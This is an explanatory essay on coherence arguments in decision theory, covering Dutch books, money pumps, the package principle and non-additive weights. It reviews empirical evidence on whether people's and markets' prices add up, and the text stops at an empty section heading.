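# How far coherence arguments describe real choices: Dutch books, additive prices, money pumps and standing rules

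## What coherence arguments claim, and what they would have to show to describe behaviour

Coherence arguments belong to decision theory and the philosophy of probability. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, and it is coherent if it obeys the consistency rules of probability and expected utility theory. Each argument starts from one such rule for beliefs or preferences, for instance that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water should also prefer tea to water. The next step is to find a set of bets or trades that an agent that breaks the rule would accept one by one, but that together would lose it money whatever happens.

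Philosophers mostly use coherence arguments to defend the rules of coherence as standards of good thinking. Economists also use the rules to model what people and markets do. That use raises the questions of how closely people and markets follow the rules, and whether the threat of losing money is a major reason they do.

### A picnic, with numbers

A woman is deciding on Friday whether to plan a picnic for Saturday. She prefers a dry picnic to lunch at home, and lunch at home to a wet picnic. These preferences over outcomes are not enough to determine whether she should plan the picnic, because she does not know whether it will rain.

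Her credence in rain is her degree of belief that it will rain, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose it is 0.3. Her utilities are numbers for how good she considers each outcome. The two ends of the scale are arbitrary, so we can give the dry picnic 1 and the wet picnic 0. Lunch at home falls between them, and we find its utility from the gamble between a dry and a wet picnic that she considers exactly as good as the lunch. If that gamble has a 60 per cent chance of a dry picnic, lunch gets 0.6. To calculate an option's expected utility, we multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. Planning the picnic has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, which is higher than the 0.6 for lunch at home, so she should buy the sandwiches. If her credence in rain were 0.5, the picnic's expected utility would be only 0.5, so she should stay at home.

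Credences are hard to observe from outside, so they are usually measured through bets. Suppose someone's credence in rain is 0.3. Her betting price for rain is the sum at which she will either buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. If an extra dollar is always worth the same to her, and she has no other interest in the ticket, her price should be 30 cents, matching her credence. In *Dutch Book Arguments*, the philosopher Alan Hájek makes this match the first premise of the argument he examines, then lists several ways the match can fail.

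### The four axioms

The picnic calculation took the utilities and the credence as given. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), went the other way. They started from an agent's preferences between lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes come with known chances, and worked out when those preferences fit some set of utilities. In the now standard presentation there are four conditions, or axioms:

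- Completeness. Of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity. If A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence. A preference between two lotteries does not change when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. If she prefers lunch at home to a trip to the zoo, she also prefers "heads lunch at home, tails a day at work" to "heads the zoo, tails a day at work".
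- Continuity. If A is better than B and B better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse. No outcome is so dreadful that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

A representation theorem links these axioms to utilities. If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a way to assign utilities to outcomes such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. This assignment is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms.

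The theorem describes the pattern of an agent's preferences, not how the agent arrives at them. In *Bounded Rationality*, a chapter of a decision theory textbook, Wolfgang Schwarz points out that an agent can maximise expected utility without calculating it, and that stopping to calculate is often the worse option because it takes time and effort. Other representation theorems recover credences as well as utilities from preferences. But Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, reports Lyle Zynda's argument that the same preferences fit a second set of beliefs equally well, one that breaks the rules of probability, provided that the beliefs combine with utilities by an unusual formula. So even if an agent chooses exactly as a coherent agent would, its choices alone do not prove that its credences are coherent.

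### From a theorem to an argument

Suppose the picnicker will pay 51 cents for a ticket on rain and 51 cents for a ticket on no rain. If she buys both, she spends $1.02 on tickets that together pay exactly $1, whether or not it rains. A supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayesian epistemology uses these numbers as its example of a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable at the agent's own prices but together lose money whatever happens.

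Every coherence argument starts from a theorem that if an agent breaks some rule R, some set of bets or trades that it finds acceptable leads to a sure loss. The argument adds the premise that a sure loss is bad by the agent's own standards, and concludes that the agent ought to obey R. As Christensen puts it, "a theorem is not an argument", and nearly all the dispute has been about the steps from the theorem to that conclusion.

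One of those steps, the converse, is easy to forget. Hájek observes that the bare form "break R and you are open to a sure loss, so obey R" has no force without it, because people who obey R might be open to a sure loss too. The argument needs a second theorem, or at least some reason to think that obeying R gives protection. For betting prices, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved independently in 1955 that nobody can make a Dutch book out of prices that obey the probability rules. That protection covers only those rules, so an agent whose prices obey them today may still be open to a loss through the way it revises its prices tomorrow.

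The usual construction for preferences is a money pump, a sequence of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with what it started with or could have kept, minus a payment. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) tries to build one against violations of each of four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. He thinks he succeeds for the first three, but for continuity he finds only something close to a money pump. If exploitation disciplines behaviour, we should therefore expect it to do so less for continuity than for the others. Hájek also doubts continuity, which he thinks theorists impose mostly for mathematical convenience, so that utilities are real numbers.

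The arguments have two main sources. Frank Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability" (1926) remarks, almost in passing, that a cunning bettor could make a book against someone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability. Bruno de Finetti independently developed the same idea into a theorem about betting odds, and introduced the word "coherent" for odds that are safe from such a book. The money pump came later, when Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, imagined a job candidate whose preferences among three posts ran in a circle, and a department head who charged him a fee for each switch. They credited Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation with the inspiration.

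### A standard, a description or a tendency

On the reading that most philosophers intend, "obey R" has little to do with how anyone actually behaves. Hájek takes the standard to be an ideal for agents who see every logical consequence of what they believe, and he contrasts such agents with human beings. A survey showing that everyone breaks R would not count against this normative reading.

On the descriptive reading, R is a claim about how agents actually choose, and that survey would refute it. This reading is as old as the arguments. In a passage that Christensen quotes, Ramsey proposed as a "law of psychology" that a person's behaviour follows mathematical expectation, and he defined degrees of belief on that basis. Davidson and colleagues first defended their axioms as conditions of rationality, then separately considered the axioms' "potentialities for description and prediction",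 noting that economists had already found such schemes useful for predicting behaviour in certain areas.

Taken literally and in full, the descriptive reading is false, which Schwarz calls a commonplace of economics and psychology. In one of his examples, suppose someone is offered £100 to name the two prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic that the person is already sure of, so a perfectly coherent agent would be certain of it and collect the money. In another, two such agents would never play out a game of chess, because they would know from the start how it must end with best play. But a model can be wrong about prime factors and still be roughly right about everyday choices, such as whether to take an umbrella or which groceries to buy. The useful descriptive questions are therefore which rules people violate, in which kinds of choice,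 and by how much.

A weaker claim is that behaviour tends to move towards R. People may start out incoherent and become less so as losses, experience or second thoughts reduce their inconsistencies. This tendency reading often underlies confident remarks that incoherent agents, including future AI agents, will not stay incoherent for long. The founding texts do not argue for it. Davidson and colleagues come closest when they comment that psychoanalysis may be considered a technique for discovering preferences and resolving irrational patterns of value into rational ones, but that comment is about reflection, not losses to a bookie.

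Philosophers have strengthened the normative argument in ways that take it further from behaviour. When critics complained that most people never meet a clever bookie, several philosophers replied that the loss only illustrates a defect in the agent's evaluations, which is that the agent values the same thing differently depending on how it is described. Christensen goes further and rests his version on "simple agents", who value only money and value each dollar equally. He grants that no such agent has ever existed. Both moves help answer the complaint, but they no longer rely on an actual loss, which was the only part of the argument that could have changed anyone's behaviour.

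### What the other two readings need

The theorem can describe an agent's behaviour only if four conditions hold. The agent must act on the prices it states, and what counts as an outcome must be fixed; otherwise an observer cannot tell whether the agent obeys R. For losses to be the reason it obeys R, someone must also offer the trades, and some process must change the agent's behaviour in response to losses.

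An agent loses nothing from incoherent prices if it never trades at them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that anyone can prevent the loss by refusing to bet, and that assuming agents always take bets that look fair to them doesn't repair the argument, because the assumption is false. Ramsey had already remarked that people may not want to bother with trifles. A person who states a price of 51 cents might be willing to trade at it, or might only be trying to be polite to a researcher. Davidson and colleagues saw the same difficulty for preferences and left it open, noting that an economist might measure how long a man will work for one thing rather than another, while a psychologist might take his word for it. These measures may disagree, so a finding of incoherence under one may disappear under the other.

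A finer description of outcomes can remove almost any violation of coherence. Suppose a man chooses A over B, then B over C, then C over A. The three choices happen at different times, so if A on Monday is a different outcome from A on Wednesday, he has broken no rule. Davidson and colleagues used this device to defend transitivity against apparent counterexamples. They also saw that if each choice reveals only a momentary ranking, nobody could ever establish how a man ranks more than two things. Gustafsson avoids this problem by treating two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. That works for his purpose, but a psychologist cannot use it so easily. She would have to settle what is rational before she could count inconsistencies, and her count would then partly reflect her own view of what people ought to care about.

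The "sure loss" in the theorem happens only if somebody places and settles the right bets, and most people rightly think that nobody around them will. A counterparty could also take the opposite side of every bet and give the incoherent agent a sure gain. The danger is real in some settings, such as one described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where the agent must post odds and accept bets at them, and the opponent is trying to make as much money as possible. Incoherent odds can bankrupt the agent there, at least if the opponent plays optimally. In some cases, the opponent would have to know a very complicated logical truth to spot the opportunity, and may not know it. A financial exchange full of professional traders is closer to this setting than a household is, so if losses enforce coherence at all, they are more likely to do so on the exchange.

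Even a real loss makes an agent more coherent only if the agent learns from it, and the standard arguments do not allow for learning. Gustafsson reasonably holds the agent's preferences fixed throughout the trades, because a change partway through would undermine the proof that the original preferences were at fault. But an agent with fixed preferences will pay again the next time. The tendency reading is about an agent that changes, and the theorem does not determine how it changes. After losing two cents on her pair of tickets, the picnicker might lower her price for rain to 49 cents, or lower both prices to 50. Either change would make the two prices sum to 1, and the loss gives her no reason to prefer one over the other. She might instead keep her prices and stop dealing with the man who sold her the tickets, which would end the losses but leave her as incoherent as before.

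She might also fail to notice the two-cent loss. Coherent people lose money too when they are wrong about the weather or a horse race, and those losses can be far larger. Hájek remarks that a certain loss of a penny is better than a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars. An agent that learned only from the size of its losses could spend a long time correcting its forecasts before it corrected the incoherence that costs it two cents.

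## The Dutch book and its assumption that prices add

The picnicker lost two cents because her prices for rain and for no rain summed to more than a dollar. Bruno de Finetti proved that somebody can make a Dutch book against any agent whose betting prices break one of three rules. No price may be negative, and a ticket that is certain to pay $1 must cost $1. Prices must also be additive, meaning that if events A and B cannot both happen, a ticket on "A or B" must cost as much as a ticket on A plus a ticket on B.

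An agent who sets a negative price, or the wrong price for a certainty, loses money on a single ticket. As Hájek explains, an agent with a negative price pays someone to take a ticket that can never cost the taker anything, and an agent who values a certain dollar at 95 cents will sell it for 95 cents. A Dutch book against prices that fail to add needs three tickets, and most of the dispute is about whether the agent has to accept all three.

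### Three tickets on a football match

Let A be a home win and B a draw, so "A or B" means the home side avoids defeat. Suppose an agent prices a $1 ticket on the home win at $0.30, a ticket on the draw at $0.30, and a ticket on avoiding defeat at $0.80. An opponent buys the home-win and draw tickets from her and sells her the ticket on avoiding defeat. She takes in $0.60 and pays $0.80 before the match.

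| Result | Cash before the match | She pays on tickets she sold | She collects on the ticket she bought | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | −0.20 | −1.00 | +1.00 | −0.20 |
| Draw | −0.20 | −1.00 | +1.00 | −0.20 |
| Away win | −0.20 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 |

The payoffs cancel in every row, so she is left with the difference in prices. If she had priced the ticket on avoiding defeat at $0.50, the opponent would have reversed all three trades and taken $0.10.

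Kemeny and Lehman's converse theorem, that prices obeying the rules are safe, has a short proof. If her prices are probabilities, then under those probabilities every ticket costs exactly its expected payoff. Every trade therefore has an expected profit of zero, and so does any finite set of trades. A set that lost money whatever happened would have a negative expected profit, so no such set exists.

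According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, Kemeny and Lehman allowed only finitely many bets and so avoided cases in which infinitely many choices, each good on its own, together lead to disaster. Hájek retells one such case from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, and each piece is worth eating, but Eve must leave the Garden if she eats infinitely many of them.

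### The largest sure gain

The loss of $0.20 is a poor measure of how incoherent the prices on the football match are, because an opponent could trade a thousand tickets of each kind and take $200. Skyrms, in *Coherence* (1987), imagines a bookie who values a ticket on each of two horses at one ounce of gold, values a ticket that pays if either wins at four ounces, and trades in any quantity. An opponent can buy a ticket on each horse for two ounces and sell the bookie the equivalent combined ticket for four. The opponent can then use the four ounces to buy two tickets on each horse, and continue in this way until the bookie has no gold left.

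To compare one set of prices with another, we have to hold the total stake fixed. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), which applies the idea to probabilities stated by AI models, looks for the largest profit that an opponent can guarantee per unit staked. This is a linear program, meaning a problem of maximising a quantity under constraints that are all simple sums. Number the events i and the possible outcomes j. Let pᵢ be the price of event i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it does not. The opponent chooses a stake bᵢ for each event, positive to buy and negative to sell. The problem is then:

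- maximise t
- subject to Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ≥ t for every outcome j
- and Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The left side of the first constraint is the opponent's profit in outcome j, so t is a profit he makes in every outcome. The largest possible t is the arbitrage profit. The stake on a ticket is the full dollar it can pay, whatever its price.

For the football match, the best stakes are 1/3 on the home win, 1/3 on the draw and −1/3 on avoiding defeat. The opponent then makes 0.20/3, or about 6.7 cents, whatever the result. His profit is (0.70 − 0.30 − 0.20)/3 after a home win, the same amount after a draw, and (−0.30 − 0.30 + 0.80)/3 after an away win.

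No other stakes do better. If the prices of the home win and the draw each rise by 0.20/3, to about 0.367, and the price of avoiding defeat falls by the same amount, to about 0.733, the prices add up and nobody can make a sure gain. No price has moved by more than 0.20/3, so a total stake of 1 can earn at most 0.20/3 more at the old prices than at the new ones. The arbitrage profit therefore equals the smallest correction that would make her coherent, measured by the price that moves furthest. A standard result about linear programs guarantees this equality for any list of events.

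### From single bets to the package

The agent found each of the three trades acceptable, but she is certain to lose only if she makes all three. Someone willing to pay x, y and z for three bets separately need not be willing to pay x + y + z for all three together. Frederic Schick made this objection in "Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps" (1986). He attacked the assumption that the value of a collection of bets is the sum of the values of the individual bets, which is now called the package principle.

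Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, shows where the argument relies on the assumption that prices add. A ticket on a home win and a ticket on a draw together pay the same as a single ticket on the home team avoiding defeat, whatever the result. It would therefore be inconsistent to value the pair differently from the single ticket. But even if each ticket in the pair is worth 30 cents on its own, the pair need not be worth 60 cents.

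Suppose our agent values the pair at 80 cents, just as she values the ticket on avoiding defeat. She will sell a home-win ticket for 30 cents if it is the only thing she sells, but once she has sold it, she asks 50 cents for the draw ticket. The opponent then pays 80 cents for a pair that he can sell back for 80 cents, so he gains nothing. Her prices for single tickets still don't add, but this book no longer works against her.

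Armendt regards the order of trades as irrelevant, because the argument is about what an agent believes at one moment. That is fair for a standard of rationality, but the order matters a good deal when describing behaviour, because real bettors remember what they have already staked.

Diecidue and Wakker (2002), in *Dutch books*, reach the same assumption without a bookie. They define a book as a set of preferences that, added together, leave the agent worse off in every case. They then take an agent with complete and transitive preferences who has a fair price for every gamble, and prove that no book exists against her if and only if she meets two conditions. One is that she prefers a gamble that pays more in every case. The other is additivity in a general form: if she prefers gamble f to gamble g, she also prefers f plus h to g plus h, for any gamble h. De Finetti stressed the first condition,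 but Diecidue and Wakker think, rightly, that additivity is the substantive one, since hardly anyone turns down more money in every case.

### Sensible prices that do not add

Armendt gives the example of a man with $2 who is on his way home. The bus costs $1, but he would rather take a cab for $6. He is happy to risk $1 on a die showing six if he stands to win $6, because he can still catch the bus if he loses. He would accept the same bet on a five by itself. But the two bets together are worth less to him than the sum of their separate values, and he refuses to take both, because two times in three he would lose both dollars and have to walk.

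Two bets can also be worth more together than separately. In an example from Skyrms, a bet that pays a sow and a boar if a coin lands heads may be worth more than two separate bets that pay one animal each, presumably because the two animals can breed. Hedging has a similar effect. Suppose one ticket pays $20 if a coin lands heads and another pays $20 if it lands tails. A cautious person might value each ticket at a little under $9, because she dwells on the chance of getting nothing, but the two tickets together are certain to pay $20. Diecidue and Wakker find such preferences natural, although the preferences allow a Dutch book, because she would sell both tickets at those prices for less than $18 in total.

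Placing one bet may also change the chance of winning another. Hájek describes a man who is confident that Labour will win an election and that his wife is in a good mood. She hates his betting on politics, so once he has bet on Labour he should pay less for a bet on her mood, although neither price was wrong when he considered each bet alone.

Some of these cases do not apply to the football book. A home win and a draw cannot both happen, so at most one of the two tickets can pay, and their prizes never combine as the sow and the boar do. Buying both tickets costs more than buying one, which may lower the value of the pair, but it also gives a better chance of winning something, which may raise it.

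### Two replies

Skyrms answers that critics who offer these counterexamples confuse two ways of combining bets. The physical aggregate of two bets pays out the goods of both. The mathematical aggregate pays, for each outcome, a prize whose utility is the sum of the utilities of the two payoffs. If a sow alone has utility 2, a boar alone has utility 2 and the pair has utility 10, then when both bets win, the physical aggregate pays 10 and the mathematical aggregate pays 4. Skyrms argues that the Dutch book needs additivity only for mathematical aggregates, where utilities add by definition. He compares the critics to someone who mixes a quart of water with a quart of alcohol, gets less than two quarts, and blames arithmetic.

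This reply protects the standard, but Skyrms accepts that it leads back to utility theory and its representation theorems, so anyone who rejects the argument for a good reason must question those too. Hájek worries that this may make the Dutch book argument redundant, because a representation theorem already supports the rules of probability. The problem is greater for someone who wants to describe behaviour. Bookmakers pay in money and farmers trade in pigs, and Skyrms grants that a mathematical aggregate need not be what anyone receives from taking both bets. We can therefore infer nothing from his reply about the prices we would observe unless money happens to track utility.

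Armendt's reply is more useful for this purpose. Suppose the man with $2 refuses the pair of bets because two small losses together hurt him more than twice as much as one. Then one loss of $2 should hurt him just as much, and he should also refuse to risk $2 to win $12 on a five, although he would risk $1 to win $6. So he is objecting to the size of the stakes. Defenders of the Dutch book usually assume that odds stay the same over some range of stakes, and within that range his reason for non-additive prices does not apply. Anyone could check for this by doubling the stake on a single bet and seeing whether the agent still accepts the odds.

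The reply covers only pairs that are worth less than their parts, as Armendt admits. In the football example the pair is worth more than its parts, since $0.80 is more than $0.30 plus $0.30. Armendt's own example is a person who pays more for one broad insurance policy than she would for two narrow ones that together cover the same risks. He doubts that such cases are common enough to spoil the argument. Their frequency has to be measured, but there is some reason to think they are common enough. Hedging is one plausible source. Diecidue and Wakker also cite a 1997 finding by Wakker and colleagues that people commonly dislike incomplete insurance, and that uneven weighting of probabilities can explain this dislike but the declining marginal value of money can't.

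### One thing at two prices

If the sure loss is only an illustration, the real fault is that the agent's choices depend on how someone describes her options. Ramsey called that absurd, and Armendt names it "divided-mind inconsistency". She puts two prices on the same thing under different descriptions, so an opponent can sell it to her at the higher price and buy it back at the lower one.

Christensen's *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized* (1996) objects that this puts the fault in her preferences, when it should lie in her beliefs. An agent with beliefs but no preferences would never trade anything, but something would surely be wrong with it if it were more confident of a home win than of the home side avoiding defeat. Christensen therefore weakens the link between credences and betting. On this account, a credence of 2/3 "sanctions as fair" a bet at two to one, whether or not the agent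 would ever place it, and a set of credences is defective if it sanctions bets that together guarantee a loss.

Both versions still rely on the package principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry objects to both philosophers that two bets may each be fair on their own without being fair together. Christensen later responded to this problem by restricting his argument to "simple agents", who value every dollar equally, which works by assuming that the values of the prizes add.

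An agent can't notice that she has priced the same thing twice until she sees that it is the same thing. Hájek points out that two logically equivalent sentences are still two sentences, and asks whether missing the connection is an inconsistency or just an oversight. Anyone who follows football knows that "the home team avoids defeat" means that it wins or draws. But if the events were long conditions in a supplier's contract, the agent might price two of them separately for years without realising that they overlapped with a third.

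Schwarz tries to do without the package principle in his blog post *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* (2018). He imagines a counterpart of the agent who has the same credences but cares only about the money from the transaction in front of her. She accepts each bet in turn because she never thinks about the others. Schwarz is, understandably, not entirely happy with this. The counterpart does not care about her total, so it is unclear why a loss in the total should count as a failure by her own standards. If she did care about it, she would no longer have an obvious reason to accept all three bets. The counterpart is still useful as a psychological portrait, because the easiest person to exploit is one who treats each bet as if it were the only one.

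### Separate prices for buying and selling

So far the agent has had a single price at which she would take either side of a bet. Few real traders have one. One reason, which the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry attributes to Darrell Rowbottom, is that the two sides of a bet can differ in value even at the same price. The seller receives money now and may have to pay later, while the buyer pays now and may receive money later. Another reason is ignorance, since someone who knows little about the teams might sensibly buy only at a low price and sell only at a high one.

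Suppose the agent keeps her football prices as midpoints, but buys at 7 cents below them and sells at 7 cents above. The opponent must now pay 37 cents each for the home-win and draw tickets, 74 cents in all, and she will pay only 73 cents for the ticket on avoiding defeat, so he loses a cent. With a margin of 6 cents, he would pay 72 cents and receive 74, for a profit of 2 cents. His profit disappears when the margin reaches 20/3 cents, about 6.7 cents, which is the arbitrage profit from the linear program.

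Two limits now replace additivity. She may not pay more for "A or B" than she charges in total for separate tickets on A and B, and she may not pay more in total for the separate tickets than she charges for "A or B". With longer lists of events, the general condition is that at least one ordinary set of probabilities must fit between her buying and selling prices for every ticket. With the 7-cent margin, 0.365 for the home win, 0.365 for the draw and 0.73 for avoiding defeat fit. Her prices then give a range for each event, such as 0.23 to 0.37 for the home win, instead of one exact credence.

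A wide gap between an agent's buying and selling prices makes incoherence hard to detect. An agent who buys every ticket at zero and sells it at a dollar is safe from a Dutch book, but we can learn nothing about her beliefs from her prices. Even with separate buying and selling prices, the argument still depends on the package principle, because the opponent needs her to honour several prices together when she may have meant each one to stand alone.

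### Weights that do not add

Diecidue and Wakker relax additivity itself. They begin with behaviour that everyone has seen. A roulette wheel has 37 numbers, and a $1 bet on one number wins $35 or loses the dollar. Many gamblers have no favourite number and would rather bet on any of them than not play. These preferences make a book, because a dollar on every number wins $35 once and loses $1 thirty-six times, for a certain loss of $1. Yet the gambler who likes one bet need not want all 37. The first bet turns an impossible win into a possible one, while a second only makes it likelier. (The casino does not need her to cover the table, either. A single $1 bet already costs her 1/37 of a dollar on average, which is the same loss per dollar staked that she would suffer for certain by betting on all 37.)

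Diecidue and Wakker notice that in such cases the good outcomes of one gamble offset the bad outcomes of another. They therefore forbid Dutch books only among comonotonic gambles. Two gambles are comonotonic if, whenever one pays more in outcome A than in outcome B, the other pays at least as much in A as in B. A home-win ticket is comonotonic with a ticket that pays if the home team wins or draws, but not with a draw ticket, because the home-win ticket pays more after a home win and the draw ticket pays more after a draw.

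An agent who avoids comonotonic books has what Diecidue and Wakker call a capacity, which gives each event a weight from 0 to 1, gives certainty a weight of 1, and never gives an event less weight than a narrower event inside it. The weights don't have to add, so they need not be probabilities. She can give 0.30 to the home win, 0.30 to the draw and 0.80 to avoiding defeat.

To value a gamble, she ranks the outcomes from best to worst and gives each one the weight it adds to the outcomes above it. Suppose a gamble pays $3 after a home win, $1 after a draw and nothing otherwise. The home win gets 0.30. Including the draw raises the weight from 0.30 to 0.80, so the draw gets 0.50. The gamble is therefore worth 3 × 0.30 + 1 × 0.50 = $1.40. Two home-win tickets and one ticket on avoiding defeat give the same payoffs and cost 0.60 + 0.80 = $1.40. Those tickets are comonotonic, so their prices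 still add, and any other price for the gamble would expose her to a book of the forbidden kind.

Her behaviour is still constrained, but less tightly. With three possible outcomes, probabilities leave two numbers free, because they must sum to 1, while a capacity leaves six. With ten outcomes, the counts are nine and 1,022. This freedom makes it easier to fit a capacity to whatever people do, so a good fit is less impressive. Diecidue and Wakker regard the weaker rule mainly as a way to describe behaviour and do not recommend it as a standard.

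### Where prices should add

As a description of real choices, the Dutch book argument predicts additive prices when the stakes are small and the agent combines her bets and sees them together. Small stakes do not put the bus fare at risk, and they make each dollar worth about as much as the last, but they must be large enough for her to bother with. Combining the bets means settling them as one total, as an investor does with a portfolio. Diecidue and Wakker observe that such combinations arise naturally in financial markets, where the ban on books becomes the principle that prices should leave no arbitrage. If she sees the tickets side by side, she may notice that two of them together pay the same as the third.

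The prediction should also hold better for three tickets than for a thousand. The blog post *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* supposes that someone has a credence of 1/1,001 in each of 1,000 events, exactly one of which must happen. Each credence has a 99 per cent chance of leading her to accept the matching bet, independently of the others. She will then accept the whole book about once in 23,000 attempts, and when she does, she loses only a tenth of a cent for each dollar that a ticket can pay. With three bets and the same 99 per cent chance for each, she would accept the whole book 97 per cent of the time.

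A respondent who prices the home win on one page of a questionnaire and "avoids defeat" on another, with no money at stake, meets none of the argument's conditions. If she prices the home win at 0.30, the draw at 0.30 and "avoids defeat" at 0.80, her prices are not additive, but the argument gave no reason to expect them to be. The same prices from a trader who holds all three tickets in one account would count heavily against the argument.

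## Whether the prices people and markets set add up

Most psychological tests of additivity resemble the questionnaire case, so their results cannot refute the Dutch book argument. They do show how closely unaided judgments add up, and therefore how much there is for losses or clever traders to correct.

### Breaking an event into parts

Unaided judgments often fail to add up. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked Stanford students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death had a given cause. On average, the students gave natural causes 58 per cent, but their averages for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes were 22, 18 and 33 per cent, a total of 73. For unnatural causes, the average was 32 per cent for the whole category, while the averages for its parts totalled 53. The true shares were about 92 per cent natural and 8 per cent unnatural, so adding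 up the parts would have improved the estimate for natural causes and worsened the one for unnatural causes.

Tversky and Koehler's explanation is that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description A has support s(A), roughly the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A against its alternative B is s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Support grows when a description is unpacked, Tversky and Koehler's term for listing its parts. A list can remind people of possibilities they had forgotten, or make familiar ones more vivid. Brenner and Koehler call a description that lists its parts an explicit disjunction, such as "death from heart disease, cancer or any other natural cause", and one that doesn't an implicit disjunction, such as "death from a natural cause". The explicit version has at least as much support as the implicit one, and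 the support for the separate parts adds up to at least as much as the support for the explicit version.

Suppose a home win, a draw and an away win each have a support of 3, but any two combined in one phrase, such as "the home side avoids defeat", have a support of only 4.5. Each result then has a probability of 3/(3 + 4.5) = 0.4 against the other two, so the three probabilities sum to 1.2. Avoiding defeat has a probability of 4.5/(4.5 + 3) = 0.6, although the probabilities of its parts sum to 0.8. Yet the probabilities of avoiding defeat and of an away win sum to 1. Tversky and Koehler also found this pattern in their data, so a test limited to an event and its opposite can miss the incoherence.

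The students might have taken the list as a hint that the researchers considered those causes important. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The researchers had plainly not chosen the digit, but the estimates still summed to more than 100 per cent.

Experts also show the effect. Stanford physicians did when they judged the possible diagnoses of a woman in an emergency room, and so did most of 32 men experienced in planning searches for missing people when they considered where a lost person might be. Unpacking can also lower a judgment. Hadjichristidis and colleagues (1999) found that students gave a lower probability to death from a natural cause when the description listed only causes that seemed unlikely. A list can apparently direct attention to weak examples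 as well as strong ones.

### Prices for packages

In *Preference Reversals of a Different Kind* (2002), John List auctioned two sets of cards at a sports-card market. One had ten good cards, and the other had the same ten plus three in poorer condition. Among people who saw only one set, those shown the larger set bid less than those shown the smaller one. People who saw both sets bid more for the larger one.

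This breaks a rule more basic than additivity, because a buyer could always throw the three poor cards away. Someone who sees only one set probably judges its average quality, which the poor cards lower. But no bidder who saw only one set contradicted himself. Christopher Hsee had found the same pattern in 1998 with hypothetical questions about sets of dinnerware and other goods, and Vonasch and colleagues (2023) reproduced most of his results in a close replication.

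Economists run a more careful test on public goods such as clean rivers, which have no market price. They describe a programme in a survey, state its cost and ask whether people would pay. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2015) compared the value people put on a package of improvements to rivers and lakes with the sum of the values they put on its parts, each presented as an addition to the ones before it.

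The test is fairer when people price each good as an addition to what they already have. A second clean river may be worth less to someone who already has one, so her prices for the two rivers, each valued on its own, need not add up to her price for both. But her price for the first river plus her price for the second as an extra should equal her price for both, provided we allow for what she has already paid for the first.

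In the survey by Desvousges and colleagues, the amount people would pay for the whole did not match the sum of what they would pay for its parts. Whitehead, in *A replication of willingness-to-pay estimates*, reports that the survey data were poor. The share of people willing to pay should fall steadily as the cost rises, but it sometimes rose and overall fell only slowly. Too many people were still willing to pay at the highest costs, so the estimate of average willingness to pay depended heavily on the statistical method. With three other methods, Whitehead found no statistically significant difference between the whole and the sum of its parts in two cases. That weakens the original result, but noisy data can easily hide a real difference.

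Whitehead also disputes the design, arguing in *A Comment on “An Adding Up Test on Contingent Valuations”* (2017) that the survey did not run the test that economic theory requires. Desvousges and colleagues replied with a list of twelve alleged mistakes. Whitehead (2024) conceded one, said that correcting it left his conclusions unchanged, and defended most of the rest as standard practice. This survey is therefore much weaker evidence against additivity than the experiments on judged probability.

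### Orderly prices at an arbitrary level

Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, asked 55 business students at MIT whether they would buy each of six products for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing they might have to buy. Students with digits in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16.

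The students' relative prices were still sensible. More than 95 per cent offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for a highly rated wine than for an ordinary one. In another experiment, the researchers asked people how much they would need to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. Those who had first considered a payment of 50 cents asked for more than those who had first considered 10 cents, but both groups asked for more when the noise was longer.

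Comparing students with different digits showed that the level of their prices was arbitrary, though any one student's prices looked like settled tastes. Additivity is also a relation between prices, so it could hold despite such an anchor. If the anchor doubles every price, prices that added before will still add. If it adds $5 to every price, they won't, because the two parts gain $10 and the whole only $5. Betting prices can shift less than prices for wine or noise, because a ticket that is certain to pay $1 gives the scale a fixed point.

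Replications suggest that Ariely and colleagues overstated the size of the effect. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, used the same kind of anchor and found very weak effects on prices for ordinary goods and none on prices for lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the noise experiment and found a much smaller, statistically insignificant difference. Ordinary prices are therefore probably less arbitrary than the keyboard figures suggest. Whatever the size of the effect, orderly relative prices alone cannot show that a person has stable underlying values.

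### A parent company worth less than its stake

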